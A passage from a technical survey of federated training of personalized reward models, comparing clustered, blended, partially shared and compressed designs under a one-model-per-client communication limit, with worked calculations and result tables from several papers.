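For K = 4 and T = 20, the right-hand side is 15. Kim and colleagues' setting, with 40 clients, is below it. Wu and colleagues' settings are also below their thresholds, which are higher because they reassign clients less often. A service with many users and few clients per round would be above the threshold unless it reassigned much less often. To return to a ratio of 1.6 with 10,000 clients and 100 per round, the server could reassign clients only every 250 rounds, or once or twice in the whole run.

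Under soft fusion, a client receives 84 models to test during the run, whether the service has 40 clients or 10,000. It trains in 50 rounds on average when there are 40 clients, but in only four when there are 10,000 and 100 train per round. In the larger service, it would download about 550 MB of models to test and 26 MB to train. It would test models about five times between two rounds of training, which takes roughly as much work as the training itself.

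Reassignment also needs every client to respond, whereas a training round needs only the clients the server has sampled. Among 10,000 phones, some will always be off or low on battery. The server could leave a client that does not respond in its old group, but then part of the assignment would be based on outdated models.

### Testing only the clients that take part

Testing only the clients that are about to train would use less communication. Suppose that every 20 rounds the server sends all K models only to the S clients in that round. A reassignment then takes K·S downloads, and the ratio falls to K/T, or 0.2 here, however many clients there are. But with 10,000 clients and 100 per round, a client has a 1% chance of being in any given test round. After 20 test rounds, about 82% of the clients would never have been tested, and their group assignments would be no better than the initial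 guess.

Alternatively, the server could test a client whenever it takes part and its last test is more than T rounds old, sending it K models instead of one in that round. This never takes more traffic than sending all K models every round, so traffic no longer grows with the number of clients. With 10,000 clients and 100 per round, training and testing together would take about 3.5 downloads per participation, compared with 21 when the server regularly tests every client. But most participating clients would then receive four models at once, which the one-model limit was meant to avoid.

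Some designs would also need changes. FedGD uses group-debiased sampling, which gives each preference group equal weight in a round, so the server needs every client's group label before it samples clients. FedBiscuit moves clients between groups to keep the groups equal in size, which requires comparing the losses of clients that are not training. Soft fusion would be the easiest to adapt, because the server needs blending weights only for the clients in the current round.

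If the limit is on the size of a single transfer, the server can spread the test over four rounds. It freezes copies of the four group models and sends each client one copy per round to test. The total traffic is the same, and the groups are a few rounds out of date by the time they are ready. This would suit a device with a cap on each session better than one with a monthly data allowance.

### Which designs keep to the limit

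A server can avoid reassignment if it knows the groups in advance. Kim's dissertation includes such a design as an idealized reference. Each fixed group has its own federated model, and the training rounds are divided among the groups in proportion to their size. Training traffic is about the same as for one shared model.

Finding the groups takes the most communication. For the real annotators, Kim trained a model on each client's data alone and compared every pair of models by their predictions on all the clients' test data. If those data had to stay local, each of the 34 clients would have to download the other 33 models, which makes 1,122 downloads before federated training began. With 10,000 clients, there would be about 100 million downloads.

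In the table, the limit covers everything the server sends before personalization, including models that clients only test. Compression would make each message smaller but would not change any of the entries.

| Design | Keeps to one model per client | Where it exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Always | Nowhere |
| Fixed groups, known in advance | Always | Nowhere, unless clients must exchange models to find the groups |
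| FedGD | Between reassignments only | Every 20 rounds in the first half of training, and once at the end of that half |
| Soft fusion | Between reassignments only | Before training, then every 20 rounds |
| Hard clustering | Between reassignments only | Every 20 rounds after warm-up, and at the final choice of initialization |
| All K models every round | Never | Every round |

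## How can several group models be trained when each client receives only one?

Hard clustering and soft fusion keep several group models on the server but send each participating client only one. Both adapt an older method, clustered federated learning, in which clients compare all the group models themselves.

### Clustered federated learning

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, assume that clients fall into K groups with different kinds of data, and that nobody knows which client belongs to which group. The server has to find the groups and train their models at the same time. Their method, the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), repeats four steps in every round:

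1. The server sends all K group models to each sampled client.
2. The client computes each model's loss on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model and returns it, along with the number of the group it picked.
4. For each group, the server averages the models that came back.

This works much like k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to their nearest center and moving each center to the mean of its points. In IFCA, the models correspond to the centers and the losses to the distances.

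The one-model limit rules out step 1, and also step 2, because a client can't compare models it hasn't received. The other steps can stay, since each client returns only one model. A later version of IFCA, described in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), has the same problem. It clusters the clients by similarity before training starts, but its server still sends every group model to every sampled client in each round.

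A server can also sort the clients into groups without asking them to test anything. In *DPMM-CFL* (2025), each client only ever receives its own group's model, and the server infers the groups, and how many there are, from the models the clients return. However, every client trains in every round, and the server must examine each returned model separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

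Ghosh and colleagues prove that IFCA converges quickly if each group model starts close enough to its group's true model. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the true models of any two groups. For linear regression, if each group model starts within Δ/4 of its true model, every round roughly halves the remaining distance, until the error reaches a level determined by noise and by clients that pick the wrong group. The proof assumes that all clients take part in every round and use fresh data each time. In experiments, IFCA could also succeed from random starting points if it was restarted several times, but each restart requires more communication.

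### What FedBiscuit tries to minimize

FedBiscuit, by Wu and colleagues, looks for the K group models that minimize

Σ_c p_c · min_k F_c(θ_k).

Here F_c(θ_k) is client c's average loss under group model k, and p_c is the client's weight, equal to its share of all training pairs. The inner minimum selects the model with the lowest loss for each client. If a client's losses under three models are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, it contributes 0.4. With K = 1, there is only one model, so the objective is the same as for FedAvg.

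With two models, one can predict the schoolchild's choice on a disputed pair and the other can predict the physicist's, so both losses can approach zero.

Wu and colleagues also require that group sizes differ by at most one client, because the finished selectors vote on pairs of responses to produce training data for one language model. If only a few clients had trained a selector, its vote would still count as much as the others'. They use an odd number of selectors so that votes can't tie.

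The size rule doesn't quite fit the objective. When the server moves a client out of its best group to even out group sizes, the client trains one model while the objective uses its loss under another.

### How FedBiscuit trains the models

FedBiscuit replaces IFCA's choice in every round with an assignment that the server remembers and occasionally updates.

The group models start out identical. During the warm-up, the server trains each one separately with FedAvg, and they end up slightly different because different clients happened to train them. For example, one model might have had a few more clients who like jokes in its last rounds. Clients who like jokes then tend to choose that model at the first reassignment, and their training pushes it further in the same direction.

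Warm-up gives the models a worse start than the proof by Ghosh and colleagues allows. Each warm-up model learns from clients of every group, so it should end up near the average of the groups' true models. If there are two equal groups whose true models are Δ apart, that average is Δ/2 from each, but the proof requires a starting distance of at most Δ/4.

Every T rounds after the warm-up, the server reassigns each client to the model with the lowest loss on that client's validation pairs. It then balances the group sizes by capping the most popular group and moving the surplus clients to groups where their loss is higher but still acceptable. It repeats this until the groups are even.

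Between reassignments, each sampled client trains only its group's model. If the models have changed since the last test and another would now suit a client better, the client can't switch until the next reassignment.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a form of expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden group memberships and fitting a model to each group. Their version, hard clustering, differs from the original in several ways:

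| Step | Wu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of group models | Three or five | Four in the main experiments |
| Warm-up | 50 rounds per model, with clients counting in proportion to their data | 20 rounds per model, with clients counting equally |
| Reassignment | Every 50 or 100 rounds | Every 20 rounds |
| Size balancing | Cap the largest group and move the surplus | Move one client at a time from the largest group to the smallest |
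| Use of the finished models | All of them vote, to train one language model | Each client picks the best one and fine-tunes it |

When Kim and colleagues balance the groups, they move the client whose loss would rise least. For example, if one client's loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.65 and another's from 0.40 to 0.90, they move the first client.

The main reason for balancing doesn't apply to the last row of the table, since personalized models don't vote. In his dissertation, Kim left balancing out of the main design and tested it as a variant, but the later paper includes it. Balancing can do harm when the true groups differ in size. Suppose they have 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, as in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, and every client is already in the right group. Balancing would still move ten clients into groups that disagree with them about level, tone or both. These clients would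 then train the wrong model until the next reassignment. At the end of training, each client can choose any of the four models, whatever the group sizes.

### How far a group model moves in one round

Both versions of FedBiscuit combine the returned models in the same way:

θ_k ← (1 − Σp_c) θ_k + Σp_c θ_{k,c}.

Both sums cover the clients from group k that took part in the round, and θ_{k,c} is the model that client c returned. The first term keeps part of the old group model.

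The rule is meant to prevent instability when few clients from a group take part. With 40 clients in four equal groups and five clients per round, a group has only one participant in about 42% of rounds and none in 22%. If the server simply averaged the returned models, as IFCA does, a lone client's model would replace the group model.

The drawback is that p_c is a share of all clients' data, so the returned models have little effect on the group model. With 40 equal clients, p_c = 1/40. Suppose one parameter in the group model is 0.20 and the only participant returns 0.60. The new value is 0.975 × 0.20 + 0.025 × 0.60 = 0.21, whereas plain averaging would give 0.60. A group has 1.25 participants per round on average, so its model moves 1.25/40, or about 3%, of the way toward the average of what they return. Even if all five sampled clients belonged to the same group, its model would move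 only 12.5% of the way, whereas FedAvg moves the shared model all the way in every round.

The difference comes from a factor that the rule for group models leaves out. When Wu and colleagues train a single selector, they multiply each client's share by the total number of clients divided by the number sampled. Here that factor would be 40/5 = 8, which would make the weights of five equal clients sum to one. Without it, and with the participants split among four groups, the weights sum to only 1/32 per group on average.

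Clients can't easily make up for this by returning models that have changed more. They train with AdamW, whose step size depends mostly on the learning rate, and each takes 30 steps per round. A group model therefore moves about as far in one round as a client's model does in a single local step (30/32 ≈ 0.94). Over the 380 rounds that follow warm-up in Kim and colleagues' longer runs, this adds up to about 12 full rounds of FedAvg. The warm-up gives each model 20 full rounds, so group models probably change more during warm-up, when clients from every group train them, than in all the later rounds. This estimate is rough because clients' changes add up to more when the clients agree.

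A server learning rate could make up for the slow updates by multiplying the group model's change in each round. Wu and colleagues list a global learning rate among their algorithm's inputs, but their update rule doesn't use it and their settings tables list no value for it. To cancel the slowdown, the rate would have to be about 32 for their summarization task, which has 53 clients, five per round, and three group models. It would have to be 60 for question answering, which has 200 clients and ten per round. Kim and colleagues build on the same code, and their published rule has no server rate. The code could still include one, but nothing in either paper suggests a rate close to that high.

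The problem gets worse with more clients. With 10,000 equal clients, 100 per round and four equal groups, each group model would move 0.25% of the way per round, so 400 rounds would amount to one round of FedAvg.

Group models that learn this slowly can still sort clients correctly, because a client only needs to identify the model with the lowest loss, even if all the models predict badly. In Kim's dissertation, hard clustering with four models put each of the four equal synthetic groups in its own cluster. With three models, it merged groups such as G2 and G4, which both prefer responses without humor, and with five it split G4.

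But clients start fine-tuning from these group models, so slow training could reduce the accuracy of hard clustering for reasons unrelated to grouping itself. Two other designs avoid this slow training. FedGD moves its temporary group models 60% of the way toward a running average of the models returned since the last reassignment. Kim's reference design with fixed groups uses ordinary FedAvg within each group, so it gives a fairer test of whether groups help.

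### Soft fusion

Soft fusion lets each client draw on all the group models. Soft versions of clustered federated learning existed before it. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022), Ruan and Joe-Wong proposed a version of IFCA in which each piece of data on a device can belong to different groups with some probability. Soft fusion instead gives each client one set of weights for all its data.

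At each reassignment, a client sets the weight of each group model in its blend by dividing that model's validation accuracy by the sum of all K accuracies. In the rounds that follow, each sampled client trains its blend and returns it. The server then updates each group model with an average of all the returned models, weighted by each client's weight for that group model, so every returned model helps update all K.

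Suppose there are two group models, and a particular weight is 0.30 in model 1 and 0.60 in model 2. Client A predicts 80% of its validation pairs correctly with model 1 and 40% with model 2, so its weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Client B has the opposite accuracies and therefore the opposite weights. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends A the blend 2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.40, and sends B 1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.50.
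2. Training moves A's value down by 0.06 and B's up by 0.06. They return 0.34 and 0.56.
3. The server sets model 1 to 2/3 × 0.34 + 1/3 × 0.56 ≈ 0.413, and model 2 to 1/3 × 0.34 + 2/3 × 0.56 ≈ 0.487.

Each group model moves all the way to its new average, so soft fusion avoids FedBiscuit's slow updates. But the gap between the two models has shrunk from 0.30 to about 0.07, even though the clients' updates pointed in opposite directions. If each client had trained only its preferred model, with plain averaging, the gap would have grown to 0.42.

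The gap shrinks because the server mixes the models twice, once before training and once after. Let g be the gap, d the difference between a client's two weights, and u the distance that training adds between the clients. For two clients with mirrored weights, the gap after a round is

d × (d × g + u).

In the example, d is 1/3 and u is 0.12. If both stayed constant, the gap would settle at 0.045. The two group models would then be nearly the same, but small differences can still change predictions when the reward margins are close to zero.

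Weights based on accuracy also tend to be fairly even, because random guessing still gives about 50% accuracy. Suppose the server had a perfect model for each of the four synthetic groups. A client in G1 would get 100% accuracy from its own group's model, 50% from each of the G2 and G3 models, and 0% from the G4 model. Its weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so half of its blend would come from models that are wrong about either level or tone.

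Blending adapters can also distort their effect, because an adapter changes the base model through the product BA, but the server averages the matrices B and A separately. If B and A were single numbers, one adapter might have B = 1 and A = 2 and another B = −1 and A = −2. Both products are 2, but the averages of B and A are both zero, so the blend leaves the base model unchanged. Averaging the products would be exact, but a blend of four rank-8 adapters can have rank 32, and sending it takes as much data as sending all four, which defeats the purpose of the one-model limit.

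### Why the group models start out identical

Adapters usually start with random values in A and zeros in B, so that training begins from the unchanged base model. The product BA is then zero for all K adapters, so they make the same predictions whatever their values of A, and every client gives each adapter a weight of 1/K.

With soft fusion, this tie would never break. Because the weights are equal, every client would receive the same blend, and the server would compute the same average for every group model. After one round, the K adapters would be identical in both matrices. They would get equal accuracies again at the next reassignment, so the design would keep training K identical copies of one model.

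Soft fusion has no warm-up to make the adapters differ, so Kim and colleagues start each adapter with different small values. The server generates random matrices and makes their columns orthogonal (at right angles to each other). It gives each adapter its own set of these columns for both A and B, and multiplies B by about 0.005 to keep the adapter's initial effect small.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix has two rank-1 adapters. The first adds 0.005 to only the top-left entry, and the second adds 0.005 to only the bottom-right entry. The first adapter then responds only to the first input and changes only the first output, while the second does the same for the second input and output, so neither can reproduce the other's effect. For four adapters of rank 8, the server needs 32 separate input directions and 32 separate output directions, which is possible because the smallest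 matrix dimension in Qwen2-0.5B is 128.

These starting differences are random, so they contain no information about what anyone prefers. The first accuracies should all be near 50%, and they differ only by chance. Suppose a client measures 52% accuracy for one of two models and 48% for the other, so its weights are 0.52 and 0.48 and d is 0.04. The orthogonal start breaks the exact tie, but for two clients with mirrored weights, the first round would shrink the original gap to 0.16% of its size and add only 4% of the distance that training puts between the clients.

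FedGD also starts its group models with BA = 0, but it breaks the tie by assigning each client to a group model at random for the first 20 rounds. As a result, each model trains on a different set of clients, without a warm-up or special starting values.

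## Can clients share only part of a model, or send something smaller?

In the designs described so far, clients exchange whole adapters and personalize them after the last round. A client can instead keep part of its model local and train it together with the shared part in every round. The server then needs only one shared part, which fits the one-model limit. In other designs, clients and the server exchange reward scores or heavily compressed summaries in place of most of the weights.

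### A shared adapter with a personal head

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model in this way. It trains the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the reward is implicit in the model's own probabilities. Because it does not train a separate reward model, its results are only indirect evidence about reward modeling.

Most of their experiments use DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million weights. Each client has the same frozen base model and four trainable parts:

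| Part | Weights | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter | 0.3 million | Travels in every round |
| Bottleneck adapter, which adjusts the features before the two heads use them | 0.4 million | Stays with the client |
| Language-model head, which turns features into word probabilities | 38 million | Stays with the client |
| Reward head, which turns features into a score | 0.2 million | Stays with the client |

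The server stores one adapter, about 0.6 MB at 16 bits per weight. Each client stores about 77 MB of personal weights.

DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref. The implicit reward margin is

m_imp = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)].

It is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. FedPDPO adds an explicit margin m_exp, the difference between the reward head's two scores, and minimizes

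−log σ(β(m_imp + w·s·m_exp)).

The factor s brings the two margins to the same average size, w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, and β is 0.1. Suppose the probability of the preferred response has doubled and that of the rejected one hasn't changed, so m_imp = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose also that the reward head scores the two responses 3 and 1, s is 0.25, and w is 1. The combined margin is then 0.69 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.19, and the loss is about 0.64.

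One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the shared adapter to every client.
2. Each client freezes the adapter and trains its personal parts.
3. It then freezes the personal parts and trains the adapter.
4. It returns the adapter, and the server averages the adapters in proportion to each client's data.

Zhu and colleagues compare FedPDPO with FedAvg and four personalized methods. Per-FedAvg trains a shared model to adapt quickly, FedAMP gives each client its own mixture of other clients' models, and FedPer and FedRep keep part of the model local. They test each method with both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, here with a ready-made reward model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the language model gives the preferred response a higher probability, averaged over five runs.

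| Data and number of clients | FedPDPO | Best other method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 | 87.41 | 83.40 | 4.01 |
| Film reviews, 10 | 85.23 | 80.43 | 4.80 |
| Secure code, 3 | 96.92 | 95.21 | 1.71 |
| Secure code, 11 | 92.80 | 88.25 | 4.55 |
| Three different datasets, 3 | 73.44 | 70.61 | 2.83 |

With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, the gain on the three different datasets is 2.38 points.

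The clients in these experiments have different data, but they aren't designed to have conflicting preferences. In the film-review data, every client prefers the positive text, but some have easier pairs than others. In the code data, every client prefers the secure program, but their programs are in different languages. In the last row, one client has questions answered from web sources, another has Python code, and the third has general instructions. The gains therefore don't show whether a personal head can handle clients with opposite preferences, such as G1 and G4 in Kim and colleagues' synthetic data.

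Part of the gain may also come from extra training, because FedPDPO's clients make an additional pass over their data in each round to train the personal parts. The experiments don't include clients that train alone or clients that fine-tune the finished FedAvg model, so it's hard to tell whether personalizing during training is better than personalizing afterward.

The reward head seems to help. With ten film-review clients, accuracy falls from 85.23% to 81.94% without the reward head, and to 82.44% without the bottleneck adapter. But the test uses only the language model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure how well the reward head alone would predict choices.

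All clients take part in every round, for 20 rounds on the first two kinds of data and 10 on the third. If the server sampled 5 of 40 clients each round, a client would wait about eight rounds between updates, and its personal parts would have been fitted to an old adapter. In a service with thousands of clients, the wait would be much longer. Such clients would probably need some fine-tuning at the end anyway.

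### Why clients can share most of the weights

Sharing part of an adapter makes sense if people's preferences differ along a few common dimensions. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to train personalized reward models. All users share the adapter matrix B, and each user c has a personal matrix A_c. The columns of B are directions in which the model can change, and A_c determines how user c's model moves along them.

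A few directions might be enough to capture how clients differ. For example, Kim and colleagues' four synthetic groups differ only in level and tone. If one direction controls how much the model rewards elementary explanations and another controls how much it rewards jokes, each group has a different combination of positive or negative weights on the two. Clients from all four groups can help learn the directions, and each client then has to learn only its own combination.

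Sharing B can also prevent opposite preferences from canceling out. Suppose the reward margin of an elementary explanation over a PhD-level one is b × a_c, where b is shared and a_c is personal. If b is 0.5 and a_c is 1 for the schoolchild and −1 for the physicist, the margins are 0.5 and −0.5. These correctly predict each client's preference, and both clients' training pushes b up. If the margin were just b, their training would push b in opposite directions.

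This works only once a_c has the right sign. FedPDPO's order of training should help, because each client fits its personal parts before it changes the shared adapter.

Liu and colleagues prove that sharing B requires fewer preference pairs than training either all of the weights or a separate adapter for each user. Intuitively, this is because the same data have to determine fewer weights. With the adapters described earlier for Qwen2-0.5B, 40 clients with separate adapters train about 132 million weights in total. If they share B, they train 2.3 million shared weights plus 1.03 million personal weights per client, which is about 44 million in total, or a third as many.

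Language models trained on the learned rewards are guaranteed to come close to the best possible result, except for an error that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are. If someone's taste requires a direction that B lacks, more data from that person won't help.

Liu and colleagues test the method on Reddit summaries, the same dataset that Kim and colleagues use for their real annotators. With Llama-3 8B, it predicts 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, it predicts 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. These gains are modest. The method assumes that all users' data are in one place, so the results support the idea of sharing B but don't test it in federated training.

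In a federated version, clients could send B and keep A_c local. For Qwen2-0.5B, B makes up 69% of the adapter, so this would shrink the message from 6.6 MB to 4.5 MB. Sending A instead would shrink it to 2.1 MB. Liu and colleagues mention two federated methods that treat the matrices differently. FedSA-LoRA shares one matrix and keeps the other local, while FFA-LoRA keeps one fixed and trains only the other.

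Clients can also personalize an adapter during training without splitting it. *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes pFLAlign, a general method in which clients exchange the whole adapter with the server and each client stores a personal offset. At the start of a round, the client adds its offset to the shared adapter. During training, it weakens the parts of the offset that its current data no longer support. It then sends the trained adapter to the server and saves the difference between the trained and shared adapters as its new offset. The server still stores one adapter, but the message is no smaller. The client must keep the offset and two sets of training statistics, each as large as the adapter.

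### Sharing reward models once and training a router

Clients can't average their models' parameters if the models have different architectures. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, avoid this problem with MoR (mixture of rewards), a method for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model, and the clients then train a small router together. For each prompt and response, the router assigns every reward model a weight, and the final reward is the weighted average of the models' scores.

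The paper has two versions, from February and May 2026, with the same title and authors but different designs. In the February version, every client uploads its reward model and downloads the complete set, and after that only the router is sent. In the May version, the reward models stay on the clients' devices.

The February design exchanges a large amount of data at the start in return for smaller messages later. Suppose there are K clients, each reward model has size M, the router has size q, and the method it replaces sends a message of size a in each direction. A client uploads its own reward model and downloads the other K − 1, for a total of K·M. It then saves 2(a − q) in each round it takes part in, so it breaks even after

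K·M / (2(a − q)) rounds.

The table uses 16 bits per weight and a router of negligible size, which is the best case for routing.

| Method replaced | Clients and their reward models | Initial traffic per client | Rounds to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging whole models | 3 clients, 3 billion weights each | 18 GB | 2 |
| Averaging whole models | 40 clients, 0.5 billion weights each | 40 GB | 20 |
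| Averaging adapters | 40 clients, 0.5 billion weights each | 40 GB | 3,000 |
| Averaging adapters | 40 clients, each model stored as a 6.6 MB adapter | 0.26 GB | 20 |

The first row is close to the experiments of Lu and colleagues, who train the router for five rounds with three clients. Routing clearly saves traffic there compared with averaging whole models, but it saves traffic compared with averaging adapters only if the reward models are themselves adapters on a common base. A client in Kim and colleagues' longer runs takes part in about 50 rounds, more than the 20 needed in the last row, but a router half the size of an adapter would raise the 20 to 40. With 10,000 clients, routing would take 5,000 rounds to make up for the traffic of the initial exchange, even in this case.

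The initial exchange also reduces privacy because every client receives a model that predicts each other client's choices. In ordinary federated averaging, only the server could build such models.

In the May version, the server writes candidate responses to public prompts, and the router picks one client to score each response. The client returns a single number. The server stores the router and the language model it is training, but no reward models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily take less traffic than averaging adapters, because the server has to send images to the clients. Text would be much smaller. If a prompt and response take 2 KB, 20,000 requests come to 40 MB across all clients, about as much as six adapters. But clients have to be online while the server trains the language model.

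The May version also tests whether an attacker can use the returned scores to tell if a particular pair was in a client's training data. The attack did no better than guessing. The server can still learn a client's tastes by asking it to score responses, since that is how the method works.

Scores from different clients need a common scale, since one client's scores might center on 10 and another's on 0. If the router sent two responses to different clients, the one scored by the first client would usually rank higher, whatever its quality. In the May version, each client subtracts its average score and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, the average accuracy of the trained language model on the clients' three tasks fell from 79.99% to 62.06%.

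With this step, MoR did better than averaging the reward models' weights, which gave 69.70%. The language model scored 76.40% before any of this training, so weight averaging made it worse. Lu and colleagues also found that the router with its chosen reward model ranked 69.81% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.67% for a reward model trained on one client's questions about books, maps and posters. In February, with reward models of the same architecture, MoR's lead over weight averaging was much smaller. An AI judge gave MoR 8.58 and weight averaging 8.25 on medical images, 9.06 and 9.05 on images containing text, and 8.15 and 8.08 on detailed descriptions.

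These clients specialize in different kinds of images, and the router can recognize the kind of image from its input, but it doesn't receive the identity of the person asking. If the schoolchild and the physicist submit the same two explanations, the router gives both the same weights and therefore the same ranking. MoR can choose the right expert for a question, but it can't rank the same pair differently for people who disagree, so it doesn't produce a personalized reward model in the sense used here.

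### One-bit sketches

Compression reduces the amount of data sent when clients and the server exchange weights. *Personalized Federated Learning with Bidirectional Communication Compression via One-Bit Random Sketching* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes pFed1BS, a method that compresses both the upload and the download.

Each client has its own model, whose n weights form a vector w. The client multiplies w by a random matrix Φ to get m numbers, with m about a tenth of n, and sends the server only their signs, called the one-bit sketch. All clients can generate the same Φ from a shared random seed, so the matrix doesn't need to be sent. For each position in the sketch, the server takes a vote weighted by how much data each client has, and it sends back the resulting signs, v.

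In the next round, each client trains on its own data with a small penalty for entries of Φw whose signs differ from those in v. Suppose Φw = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7) and v = (+, +, −, −). The signs differ in the second and third positions, so the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, multiplied by a small constant. An entry with the wrong sign adds more to the penalty the further it is from zero.

Cheng and colleagues test pFed1BS on image classification with 20 clients that hold different mixtures of classes. OBDA, one of the methods they compare it with, sends one bit per weight in each direction but trains a single shared model. The table gives accuracy, with traffic per round for all clients in parentheses.

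| Dataset | FedAvg | OBDA | pFed1BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.21% (31.06 MB) | 92.54% (0.97 MB) | 97.83% (0.10 MB) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.40% (31.06 MB) | 78.51% (0.97 MB) | 84.15% (0.10 MB) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.78% (42.85 MB) | 73.26% (1.34 MB) | 85.21% (0.13 MB) |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.60% (2,336 MB) | 42.47% (73 MB) | 52.88% (7.3 MB) |
| SVHN | 96.33% (42.85 MB) | 84.32% (1.34 MB) | 95.07% (0.13 MB) |

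pFed1BS uses about 1/320 of FedAvg's traffic and loses little accuracy, except on CIFAR-100, the dataset with the most classes. But each client keeps a complete model and trains it locally throughout, and the comparison includes no clients that train alone. Some of the accuracy may owe nothing to the sketches. That matters for reward modeling, where clients that train alone may do poorly.

The same compression would shrink the 6.6 MB Qwen2-0.5B adapter message to about 41 KB, so the server could send four sketches using far less data than one adapter. However, clients can't run a sketch on their validation pairs, so they couldn't use sketches to choose among group models as they do in FedBiscuit. A new client also couldn't download a finished initialization, because the server never has one. Every existing client trains in every round, even when the server doesn't sample its sketch, which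 would be a heavy load for a phone.

Adapters might cause a further problem, because flipping the signs of both B and A leaves their product unchanged but reverses every sign in the sketch. Two clients could therefore have identical reward models and opposite sketches. Starting all clients from the same adapter should make this less likely.

### Lowering the rank

A simpler way to shrink the message is to lower the adapter's rank. Zhu and colleagues tried five ranks in FedPDPO and averaged the accuracy over their five settings. The average was 86.52% at rank 4, 87.16% at rank 8 and 88.56% at rank 64. They report 86.83% at rank 16 and conclude that it does worse than rank 8, but the five accuracies they list for rank 16 average 87.23%. Using that average, accuracy rises slowly with rank. Going from rank 8 to rank 64 adds 1.4 points and makes the message eight times as large.

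Halving the rank from 8 to 4 reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, although the loss might be larger when clients disagree. At rank 4, a server could send two group models in a message the size of one rank-8 adapter, and the client could choose between them. Whether that would be worth the lost accuracy depends on how much group models help.

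## Is one shared model a better starting point than one model per group?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a client does best if it starts from a model trained only by like-minded clients, as designs with several group models assume. The rationale for these designs is that a group model never has to average over opposite preferences. The study gave clients different starting models and let each client fine-tune on its own pairs. With four equally large preference groups, the shared model started out no better than guessing, but after ten local steps it did slightly better than models trained on each client's true group.

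### The test bed

The direct evidence comes from the 40 synthetic clients, here ten in each of the groups G1 to G4, and from the 34 real annotators. Kim and colleagues kept only annotators who appear in all three parts of the Reddit dataset and judged at least 100 pairs. These 34 annotators have 144,502 pairs in total, an average of 4,250 each, and their preference groups, if any, are unknown.

The base model is Qwen2-0.5B unless noted otherwise. Each client has 50 test pairs, for a total of 2,000 synthetic pairs and 1,700 real ones. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points when both score near 92%, and about 1.7 points when both score near 62%. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and the 400-round results below come from a single random seed.

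Kim and colleagues compare the shared model with two baselines trained centrally, without the requirement that data stay with clients. The first is a pooled model trained on all clients' pairs. The second is a set of true-group models, one per preference group, each trained on the pairs from that group's ten clients.

### Four equal groups

After 200 rounds, the shared model predicted 50.40% of held-out choices correctly before fine-tuning and 93.45% after ten local steps. The true-group models went from 92.20% to 91.45%, and the pooled model from 50.45% to 52.15%.

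The shared model predicted 50% of choices correctly on average, but only about 20% in G2 and 80% in G3, so it leaned toward PhD-level and humorous responses. Some lean is unavoidable with five clients per round, because an odd number of clients can't split evenly between two sides of an axis. The single-model run in Kim's dissertation leaned differently, with over 60% accuracy in G1 and G3, the groups that like jokes, and under 40% in the other two. In Kim and colleagues' run, ten steps brought every group above 90%.

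With 400 rounds of training, the results were as follows (in percent):

| Starting model | No fine-tuning | 10 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 49.20 | 49.95 | 58.05 |
| Pooled | 51.80 | 53.70 | 55.40 |
| True group | 92.10 | 92.15 | 91.60 |
| Shared | 50.35 | 92.45 | 94.70 |
| Hard clustering, four models | 68.80 | 66.90 | 71.45 |
| Soft fusion, four models | 51.70 | 62.40 | 71.30 |

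After ten steps, the shared model led the true-group models by 2.0 points at 200 rounds. At 400 rounds it led by only 0.3 points, or six of 2,000 test pairs, so the two were roughly equal. After 80 steps, its lead was 3.1 points, or 62 pairs, which is more than sampling error would explain.

Its lead over the pooled model is much larger, almost 40 points after both 10 and 80 steps. After 80 steps, the pooled model is slightly behind the untrained base model.

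A true-group model has the clear advantage of needing no fine-tuning. Ten steps of fine-tuning the shared model use 160 labeled pairs, but a real user might have labeled only 20. These experiments don't test how well the shared model adapts with so few pairs.

### Real annotators

The shared model also did best among these starting models with the 34 annotators, but the differences were smaller:

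| Starting model | No fine-tuning | 80 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 51.24 | 52.12 | 54.59 |
| Pooled | 58.06 | 57.06 | 61.00 |
| Shared | 60.82 | 61.53 | 63.00 |
| Hard clustering, four models | 59.12 | 58.53 | 57.06 |
| Soft fusion, four models | 60.88 | 58.71 | 57.00 |

After 240 steps, the shared model's 2.0-point lead over the pooled model could be due to chance, but its lead of about 6 points over the two group designs is probably real. Both group designs lost accuracy during fine-tuning. Hard clustering was slightly more accurate with two group models (58.94%) than with three (57.52%).

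Kim and colleagues also tried two larger base models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and Google's Gemma-2B. Each cell gives accuracy before fine-tuning and after 240 steps.

| Starting model | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 49.59 → 61.12 | 58.53 → 67.71 |
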